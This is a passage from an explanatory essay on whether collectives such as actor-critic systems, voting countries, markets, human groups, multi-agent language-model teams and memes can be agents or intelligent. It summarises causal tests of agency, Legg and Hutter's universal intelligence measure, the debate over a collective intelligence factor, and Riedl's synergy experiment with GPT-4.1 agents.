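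distribution of τ(outcomes) in the detailed model after y = distribution of outcomes in the simple model after ω(y)

We get the same result whether we intervene on the members and then summarise, or summarise first and then intervene on the single agent. Something counts as an agent in either model if its policy is always a rational response to some utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues usually use "rational" to mean a best response, where no other policy would give a higher expected score if everything else stayed the same.

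The main example is the actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends on how accurate that prediction is. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

Suppose the world has a good state, which pays a reward with probability 0.8, and a bad state, which pays with probability 0.2. The first action leads to the good state with probability 0.7, and the second with probability 0.1. An accurate critic rates the first action at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the second at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the actor chooses the first. If someone swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the critic's ratings change to 0.38 and 0.74, and the actor switches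 to the second action. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choices match the single agent's for all such probabilities.

The simple model shows that the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the state of the world. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, designed for single agents, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has such an incentive.

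The result still depends on which interventions we consider. The simple model, which treats the system as a single reward-seeking agent, leaves out the critic, so the proof doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it overrated the second action, the actor would choose that action even when it brought less reward, and the simple model's prediction would be wrong.

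### What the test rules out

Without some restriction, anything could pass the test. Suppose we give a stone a utility function that assigns the same score to every outcome. Whatever the stone does is then a best response, because no alternative would score higher. Calling the stone an agent in this sense doesn't help us predict what it will do, so it can't lead to a false prediction.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. A thermostat that always turns on the heating below 18 degrees doesn't qualify, because its rule stays the same when the room gets colder. A householder who lowers the thermostat setting when fuel prices rise does qualify. The restriction still admits some empty cases, since something that changed its policy for no reason would be maximising a constant score. Anyone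 who uses the test therefore also has to find a goal that narrows down what the group will do.

Proposition 16 in the paper states conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It has three assumptions:

- Every intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.
- The simple model keeps all the information about the inputs to the group's decision, so two situations that differ for the members also differ for the group.
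- The members whose behaviour makes up the group's decision have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever happens elsewhere in the system.

The proof compares any two settings of the group's circumstances. The members' policies are fixed, so the members respond to the same inputs in the same way in both settings. The simple model distinguishes every input that the members do, so the group's policy is also the same in both. The group therefore never adapts its policy, so it is not a non-trivial agent.

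An example shows why the assumption about information matters. Suppose one clerk in an insurance office approves every small claim and another rejects every large one. A model that records each claim's arrival but not its size will show the approval rate rising when small claims become more common. The office will seem to have changed its policy, although both clerks are doing what they did before.

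The unchangeable contracts of Tornado Cash satisfy the assumption about fixed policies. If the other assumptions also held, no number of these contracts linked together would form a non-trivial agent on their own. The result doesn't extend to the people who use them, who can change their behaviour when the law or the price of a transaction changes. It also offers limited reassurance about AI agents, because a language model can read about a change in its circumstances and act differently even if its developer never alters the model. Whether this counts as a new policy or as the old policy with a new input depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

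A group whose members share a goal may still not act as a single agent would. Suppose two colleagues can each use an old filing system or a new one. Each scores two points if both use the new system, one if both use the old one, and none if they choose differently. If both use the old system, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both desks would choose the new system immediately, so modeling the pair as one agent fails. The model succeeds if each colleague correctly assumes that the other will adapt and chooses accordingly.

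### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how closely voting makes a country resemble a single agent. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The first two terms are the benefit from polluting, which eventually declines, and the last is the harm from everybody's pollution. The values of a, b and d varied from citizen to citizen.

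The researchers then lowered *a* for different citizens by different amounts, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. For each change, they calculated the pollution levels at which the countries' votes would be in equilibrium. The simple model treated each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences should alter the country's utility function, then tested its predictions on 500 more. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention.

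The study compared three voting rules for setting a country's pollution level. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for them. Payments give each citizen an incentive to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote, so that as many citizens want more pollution as want less. Under the random dictator rule, the country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

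| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. A country with a random dictator consistently pursues the winner's goal after each draw. But the next winner may have quite different preferences, so no single goal predicts what the country will do.

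The figure of 95.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the one-agent model was bound to fit. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting maximises exactly that sum. The remaining error comes from estimating the model. Jørgensen and colleagues point this out and describe their work as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism.

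The median result is more informative, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed it. But the researchers drew every citizen's preferences from the same fairly narrow ranges, so the middle citizen probably resembled the average one. A country split into two hostile camps might be harder to model as one agent. The baseline was also weak, since it ignored the interventions. A neural network with the same data and no assumption about agency might have beaten it too. Each country voted on a single number, so the discursive dilemma, which requires connected propositions, could not arise.

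### Does the answer depend on the observer?

These tests all leave some choices to whoever applies them. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency always depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. A frame has four parts: a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the agent is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

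A chain of franchised restaurants can count as one agent or several, depending on where we draw its boundary. The head office sets the menu, but independent owners run the restaurants and hire the staff, so we could reasonably count the head office alone or include the owners. The head office alone may be an agent with a clear plan for expansion. If we include the owners, some of whom are fighting the plan in court, we may find several agents in conflict.

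*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead looks for agency in how a system processes information, and reserves it for the highest of three classes of processing. Some philosophers of biology also reject boundaries drawn by an observer. According to Fourie, they hold that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings and have norms that come from the conditions of its own survival.

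The objection is too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who choose the same frame can measure a train's speed and agree. Similarly, once we have settled the boundary and the range of interventions, whether the one-agent model predicts what the group does is a factual question. Abel and colleagues go further than they need to when they call the choices arbitrary. A frame that put a company's sales staff outside the company would make the company's behaviour much harder to predict, which is a good reason to reject that frame.

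### Corporations, states and markets

A well-run corporation satisfies List's conditions on any sensible choice of boundary. Its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its targets and budgets guide what its staff do, and its decision structure connects the two. It tends to respond to interventions, such as a new tax, as its goals would lead us to expect. Some results of its activity may still serve no goal. The inquiry found widespread sloppiness at the company behind the Herald of Free Enterprise, but this need not have been a means to any of the company's goals.

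States also represent the world, through censuses and intelligence reports for example, and pursue goals through officials. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) note in *The Digital Gorilla* that diplomats treat a government as a single actor even though its decisions emerge from internal coalitions and bureaucracies. This works better for some matters than for others. A government at war may coordinate its departments closely, while in peacetime one ministry might subsidise sugar and another campaign against it. A state's goals can also change when power changes hands. Over several elections, it may look a little like the simulated country with a random dictator, which had a clear goal after each draw but no stable goal across draws.

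Markets are harder to classify because the tests give different results. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, something functions as an actor when others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. Market prices come close to meeting this standard, since a baker can't ignore the price of flour. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues still exclude markets for lacking a "recognizable locus of agency". Many people's separate decisions produce the price, and there is no organised unit that could initiate a decision or carry one out.

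Jørgensen and colleagues, by contrast, include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups we might intuitively see as one agent, even though its members have different objectives. Standard economic theory gives this idea some support. If nobody in a market is large enough to set prices and trading imposes no costs on outsiders, people trade the same quantity a planner would choose to maximise their total gains. If fuel becomes more expensive for grain farmers, a model with a single planner correctly predicts how far output will fall. An idealised market could therefore pass the behavioural test.

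A market that behaves as if a planner were maximizing total gains would still fail List's conditions because, like the grain market after a poor harvest, it has no goal of its own. We also don't need the planner to explain what happens, since economists can derive the same prediction from the aims of the buyers and sellers. The planner model can also fail in real markets. If one trader buys up most of the grain and holds it back to raise the price, total gains fall even though everyone is still pursuing their own interests.

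It is therefore better to say that a market sometimes behaves like an agent than that it is one. The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary speech because people use the same name for a market and the organisation that runs it. A stock exchange is often a company with a board, a budget and a plan to win business from its competitors. That company can be an agent even though the trading on its exchange is not.

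## How would one judge whether a collective is intelligent?

The causal test of agency is whether a single goal predicts what a group does, but a group can pursue a single goal badly. To judge its intelligence, we also have to ask how well it performs and on how many kinds of task. Psychologists wrote IQ tests for people answering questions alone, and nobody can give such a test to a grain market. A definition of intelligence that covers collectives therefore can't require a brain or an individual test-taker.

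### Performance in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any situation, task or problem. They count anything that takes in signals and sends signals back as an agent, which is a looser definition than List's.

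The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, another guess may do better, and an intelligent player will eventually notice and switch. The player could be a person, a program or a committee that votes on each guess, because the framework covers only the signals that pass between the agent and the environment.

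Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of environments. It contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
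- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

The environments need weights because E is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that bets on simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights raise its score for doing so.

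The weights also have a large effect on the scores. Suppose a 3-bit program describes one environment and a 10-bit program describes another, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets a weighted total of about 0.113. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one gets about 0.063. People mostly set up large organisations to deal with complicated situations, so the formula may undervalue what those organisations do best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, it is hard to justify these weights over others that would rank the same agents differently.

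Nobody can calculate an exact score either, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computation can approach the true value but never reach it. A practical test would have to run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and estimate how complex each one is. The definition is still a useful standard because it depends on success at many different tasks, not on what the agent is made of.

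### What a tester has to fix first

To apply this standard to a group, we first have to decide where the group ends, what counts as an input to it and what counts as one of its actions. For example, we could reasonably test how well a bakery plays chess with or without letting it hire, but the two tests would measure different things. With a fixed staff, the bakery can play about as well as its best player, provided the others let her choose the moves. If it can hire a grandmaster, it can play like one within a week.

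A collective's score also depends on what we count as its input. Suppose a receptionist opens a letter warning that a machine is unsafe, and puts it in a drawer. If we count whatever any employee reads, the company has ignored a clear warning and deserves a low score, but if we count only what reaches the managers, it did as well as it could with the information it had. The first choice seems better for most purposes, since passing information to the right person is a large part of what we want an organisation to be good at.

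A collective's actions are easiest to identify when a procedure defines them, as when a company signs a contract. With a spiral persona, it is unclear whether a new post on Reddit is the persona's action or the user's. Tornado Cash has clear inputs (the transactions people send to it) and outputs (the payments it makes). But it would score very badly, because its contracts can't change and so couldn't learn anything even from the game with the coins.

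The tester also has to supply a goal. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment, so a system with no goal of its own can still receive a score. The agent and the environment take turns, so speed doesn't affect the score. A parliament that took a year for each move would score as well as one that made the same moves in a minute each, so a fair comparison between a committee and a person would also have to account for time.

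### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Psychologists who study individuals use a method that takes much less work. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at most others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise this tendency in a single score, known as general intelligence or *g*. The score typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in people's results across a set of tests.

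Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied this method to groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They recruited 699 people for two studies and assigned them to groups at random. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer, so the researchers could test whether its earlier results predicted its success at a new task.

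Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next factor for 18%. A group's *c* score predicted its result at checkers with a correlation of 0.52. Neither the average intelligence of its members nor the intelligence of its cleverest member predicted that result to a statistically significant degree.

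The tasks have less in common than the figure of 43% suggests. If five tasks had nothing in common, each factor would account for about 20%, and an average correlation of 0.28 between them is enough to raise the first factor to about 42%. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that counts only what the tasks share, the figure fell to 31%. The correlation between brainstorming and typing was only 0.13. The prediction of the checkers results is better evidence, although it rests on 40 groups.

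The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variation. When 63 people did the design task alone, their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33. For groups, the average intelligence of the members did not significantly predict the results, but *c* did.

Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at reading emotions. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*. The result about emotions may be less secure than the others. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many ordinary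 people score near the top of the eyes test, which makes them hard to tell apart.

None of this shows that a group is cleverer than its cleverest member. Woolley and colleagues compared groups with one another, and some groups could consistently do better than others even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone.

Other psychologists doubt that *c* exists or that it is anything new. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence and judged it insufficient to establish a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reported three new studies with 312 people in all. They too found that some groups did better than others across tasks, but they attributed around 80% of the differences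 to the members' own IQs. If they are right, *c* mostly reflects individual intelligence, and the way to assemble an intelligent group is to recruit intelligent people.

Two meta-analyses from 2021, which pooled the results of earlier studies, reached different conclusions. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which predicted performance on tasks not used to measure it. *g versus c* covered 19 samples with 1,359 groups and sorted them by who had done the research. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, but all the attempts by independent researchers, who contributed seven of the samples, failed partly or completely.

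This pattern is worrying, especially as Woolley and one of her original co-authors also helped write the favourable meta-analysis, but it needn't mean that anyone did anything wrong. The two camps may have chosen different tasks, and a common factor might appear when tasks have clear right answers and disappear when they are more open-ended. Results for groups that meet online are also mixed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* found a first factor that accounted for 49% of the variation in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, concludes that performance depends more on what the task requires and how the group communicates than on its members' intelligence. Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is unsettled how much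 of the difference comes from anything beyond the members' own abilities.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

The groups in these experiments knew what they were trying to do, but the economist Friedrich Hayek was interested in problems that people solve together without anyone having to state them. He argued in 1945 that the main difficulty in running an economy is that the relevant knowledge is scattered. A shipper knows which boat is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free next month. Such knowledge would go out of date before they could send it all to a planning office.

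In Hayek's best-known example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises and buyers adjust without needing to know why, as they did when grain became more expensive after the poor harvest. Firms that switch to a substitute push up its price, so its users economise too. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network because each participant needs to watch only a few numbers.

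The tin market solves a problem without any one person solving it, but it falls well short of Legg and Hutter's standard. It deals with one kind of problem and can't turn to another if someone changes the rules. It also responds only to what buyers and sellers take into account. If a smelter's smoke makes the neighbours ill and nobody charges the smelter for it, the price of tin will be too low, however quickly everyone responds to that price. Hayek argued that markets use scattered knowledge better than central planners do, which could be true even if markets aren't intelligent in any general sense.

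### Information that members hold only jointly

Hayek's argument suggests that we could also study a collective by asking whether it contains information as a whole that we couldn't find by examining its members one at a time. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this idea into statistical tests for groups of AI agents. He looks for synergy, which is information about the future that the members provide jointly but not individually.

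The textbook example is a rule called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Two people each toss a coin and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The result is 1 if their numbers differ and 0 if they match.

| First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the two numbers learns nothing about the result, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely, but someone who sees both knows it for certain. In information theory terms, each number alone carries zero bits of information about the result and the pair carries one bit, all of which is synergy.

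Riedl's macro score applies the same idea to a group over time:

S = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(X_k now; V later), summed over all members k

Here V is a number that describes the group as a whole, such as how far its combined guess is from a target, and X_k is what member k is doing. I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits we learn about B by knowing A. The score is positive when the group's present state gives more information about its future state than the total from its members taken separately.

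Suppose that V is the XOR of two members' numbers, and that both members then pick new random numbers with the same XOR. The present V predicts the next one perfectly, which is worth one bit, and neither member's number predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If each member instead holds a copy of V, each copy predicts the next V as well as V does, and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The second case shows a weakness that Riedl acknowledges. When members all know the same thing, the score falls, even if there is also some synergy. A board whose directors have all noticed that the company is running out of money could get a negative score, although it may be better able to act than a board where only one director has noticed. Riedl therefore added other tests. One of them takes the agents two at a time and separates the information they provide only together from what both provide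 and what only one provides.

Synergy is not the same as intelligence. A single electronic component can compute XOR, a synergistic function, but nobody considers the component intelligent. Riedl similarly describes synergy as a structural property that also appears in very simple systems.

### Ten agents guess a number

He tried the tests on a guessing game. Ten agents, all copies of OpenAI's April 2025 model GPT-4.1, each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents didn't exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they didn't know how many others were playing.

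The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the target is 137 and all ten choose 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all move to 14, the total is 140, which is too high, and they may alternate between the two forever. They can reach 137 if seven choose 14 and three choose 13, but nobody has told them who should choose which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first, plain set explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added instructions to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust one's own guesses to complement them.

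| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information that trios of agents gave about the group's next error | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Lasting differences between agents | Least | More | Most |

Under the plain instructions, the agents' guesses affected one another over time through the shared feedback, but the groups coordinated little towards the target. Personas made individual agents more consistent, so that some regularly guessed higher than others. Only the third condition produced agents that differed from one another and moved together in a way that was informative about the group's error. Riedl interprets this as a change from a collection of agents to an integrated group.

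The evidence for that interpretation is uneven. On the main test for pairs, the best-coordinated groups had the least synergy. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and compared them with a stricter baseline, only the third condition passed. On the macro score, about 3.5% of individual groups reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined tests were highly significant. Riedl says that synergy is difficult to estimate from such short games.

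The groups in the third condition did not win significantly more often either. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense if a good team needs people who agree on the aim but do different things to achieve it. Three other models gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop oscillating. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops as it tried to reconcile its own search with the confusing feedback.

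The agents never wrote to one another, so the experiment shows little about what communication adds. Their only link was a signal that depended on everyone's choices but did not indicate who should change, a little like a market price. If two agents had exchanged a single sentence, they might have agreed on who would go high.

Riedl also doesn't claim that a group does better than a single model. It would be surprising if a group did better in this game, because one agent that chose the total itself could halve the range every round and find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The game is difficult only because the job is divided among ten agents that can't talk to each other.

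Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring a group's collaboration gain. This is the group's performance divided by the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total budget, for example the same amount of generated text. Suppose five agents together solve 72% of a set of problems, while one agent solves 60% in the usual time and 80% when it may work five times as long. The collaboration gain is 72/80, or 0.9, so the group does worse than a single agent with the same budget. Anyone who says that a group of AI agents is more intelligent than its members should report a figure of this kind.

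### Is all intelligence social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always involved interaction between different perspectives, so they would object to treating the single agent as the natural starting point. They attribute the great advances of the past to new forms of social organisation, not better brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

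Their most striking evidence comes from inside single AI models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. According to their summary, models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write something like a debate in these steps, questioning, checking and reconciling claims from different perspectives. They call this a "society of thought". Models rewarded only for correct answers began to write this way more often. When the researchers encouraged the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved.

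The last result matters most because it comes from an intervention on the style, which gives some reason to think that the style itself helps. A correlation between debate and accuracy could have arisen because better training produced both. Even so, the result doesn't show that a society is at work. All the perspectives come from one model, and each can draw on everything written so far. Hayek's shipper, by contrast, knows something that others have no way of finding out. The process looks more like one person arguing both sides of a question in a notebook than like a group.

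Evans and colleagues add that nobody trained the models to hold internal debates. The models were rewarded for accuracy rather than debate, but they had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it argument, and the training may have brought out a habit they learned there. If so, the study supports the view that AI models owe some of their reasoning to human conversation. It gives much weaker support to the claim that larger societies of agents are the way to more powerful AI. Fan and colleagues cite findings that performance can stagnate or even fall once a system has too many agents, because they overload one another with information.

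The scribe is a better example because the grain accounts did combine knowledge from many people. But the system had an advantage over the scribe only in dealing with grain. He could also have raised a child, told a joke or found his way home, so if intelligence is judged across many environments, he was far more intelligent than the accounts he kept.

### Performance and understanding

All these tests judge a system by what it does. Some philosophers have long argued that behavior is not enough to establish intelligence, and some of their best-known examples involve collectives or can easily be adapted to them.

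In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People push notes in Chinese under the door. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules to copy out other shapes, and pushes those back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man follows one perfectly and still doesn't understand Chinese.

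A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics say that there might then be two systems in one head, only one of which speaks English. The exchange matters for organisations because a tax office may be able to apply the tax code even if no clerk in it knows the whole code. An important difference from Searle's room is that each clerk normally understands the part he or she deals with.

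Legg and Hutter reply that understanding interests them only if it makes a measurable difference. If it does, their measure already captures it, since a system without understanding will do worse somewhere. If it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care, and aren't sure what the word would mean. (Searle had in mind more than Luhmann's "understanding", which includes getting it wrong.)

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Block thought it would have no intelligence at all, however well it talked. Legg and Hutter similarly answer that if the machine solved a huge range of problems, they wouldn't mind how it did so. A practical point in their favour is that nobody could build the table, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. A real organisation that copes with many unfamiliar situations can't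 be relying on a manual with an entry for each, so its success is good evidence that it does something better than look up answers.

Block's other famous example, from 1978, is an argument against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He imagined giving a two-way radio to each of a billion people, roughly the population of China. Each person would do the job of one brain cell, sending a signal whenever certain other signals came in, and together they would control an artificial body for an hour. The nation would have the same functional organisation as a human mind, but Block found it very hard to believe that it would feel anything, such as pain if somebody stepped on the body's foot.

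Functionalists reply that the intuition is unreliable. Brain cells exchanging chemicals don't look capable of producing pain either, and we believe they do only because we feel it ourselves. Block's example is also more about feeling than intelligence. Even if he is right, the nation could steer its body around a room and answer questions as well as the person it imitates, and it would get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

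Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think consciousness depends entirely on how physical things are organised. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of an intelligent alien whose brain was spread over several detachable limbs that communicated by flashes of light. So they can't require a conscious being to have human biology or a single connected body. The people of the United States exchange huge amounts of information, and the country responds to threats, manages its resources, monitors its own condition and describes itself to other countries. Schwitzgebel could find no principled reason to count the rabbit and the alien as conscious but not the country.

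One response is to deny that a conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel thinks this rule is arbitrary. If tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and did the work of some of your cells, so that you behaved exactly as before, it would be odd to say that your consciousness had disappeared. François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule, that a system isn't conscious if it works as it does only because its parts have thoughts about the whole. Americans vote and pay taxes because they think about the United States, while the creatures in your brain needn't know you exist. This rule fits our intuitions better, but it isn't obvious why a part's thoughts about the whole should prevent the whole from being conscious.

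A materialist can also reply that the country is too loosely organised. Its citizens exchange plenty of information, but most of it is about things like dinner or football and never affects what the country does, whereas much of the activity in a rabbit's brain helps to control the rabbit. This seems the most promising answer, but it makes consciousness depend on having enough integration, and no well-supported theory specifies how much is enough. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the United States has experiences. He thinks that every theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence, and that we can't yet tell which theory to accept.

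## Can an idea that spreads from host to host be an agent?

Unlike a company, an idea that passes from host to host has no staff, budget or procedures for making decisions, yet people often talk as if ideas wanted to spread. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a theory of why ideas seem to want this. He argued that evolution needs replicators, things whose features affect how many copies of themselves they leave. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins thought that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots were too. He called these cultural replicators memes, from a Greek root for imitation.

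### How copying can look like purpose

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of the intentional stance, developed the theory in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (1990), which lists three conditions for evolution. There must be a steady supply of different items, the items must produce copies, and the number of copies an item produces must depend on how well its features suit its surroundings. These conditions don't mention genes or living things, so Dennett agrees with Dawkins that ideas evolve literally, not just by analogy.

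Suppose a chain letter circulates in two versions. One asks the reader to send it on, and the other adds that a man who broke the chain lost his job. If more readers pass on the second version, after a few rounds most of the letters in circulation will include the warning. This could happen even if whoever wrote the warning meant it as a joke. Someone who saw only the surviving letters, though, might conclude that a clever author had worked out how to frighten people into copying them.

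Dennett gives the example of conspiracy theories, whose believers can treat a lack of evidence as proof of how powerful the conspirators are, so the theories tend to survive whether or not they are true.

A meme can also spread without doing its host any good. Dennett once caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he considered dismal and had never chosen to learn. He still thinks many memes, and with luck most, spread because people value them. Elsewhere, he borrows three categories from biology: parasites harm their hosts, commensals make no difference to them, and mutualists benefit them.

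The theory can easily become empty. Dennett admits that "this meme spread because it was a good replicator" is close to a tautology, and says the approach is worth adopting only if it helps explain cases where an idea's popularity doesn't match its merit. In *The meme's eye view*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore narrows the theory by counting as memes only what people pass on by imitation, because she suspects that other kinds of learning can't sustain this sort of evolution. Other writers have counted anything learned by conditioning, or even every mental representation, which makes it hard to say what wouldn't be a meme.

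### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that much of what looks like copying isn't. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that one cultural item can help cause another very similar one without the second inheriting its features from the first.

If people in a line each look at a drawing for a few seconds and then draw it from memory for the next person, a random squiggle will probably look quite different by the tenth drawing. A slightly lopsided star will probably still be a star, and perhaps a neater one. The star lasts because people recognise it and draw one from what they already know, not because they copy it more carefully. Most of the information that keeps the drawings alike therefore comes from the people in the line. Sperber concluded that faithful copying can't explain why a tradition is stable, because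 the stability is what needs explaining.

Scott-Phillips, who turned one of Sperber's thought experiments into a demonstration, says that most researchers on cultural evolution now accept that people reconstruct ideas. They disagree about how much this matters. Sperber's followers think any causal explanation of culture has to include it, while most others leave it out of their models as a detail. *Replicate after reading* accepts much of Sperber's argument but replies that some explanations still need the notion of cultural replication.

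The objection is much stronger for some kinds of content than for others. A storyteller rebuilds a folk tale at every telling, but a person who forwards an email passes on every word, even those he doesn't understand. So we can ask in each case how much of the content came from the previous host and how much the new host supplied.

### A replicator need not have a goal

Even perfect copying would not make an idea an agent. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, compares memes to the lancet fluke, a parasite that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant and give the fluke a place to breed. Dennett calls the fluke "clueless", but its effect on the ant has a reason, which is that flukes with this effect left more offspring. He calls this a free-floating rationale, a reason that nobody needs to have in mind, and he thinks memes can acquire such reasons just as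 mindlessly.

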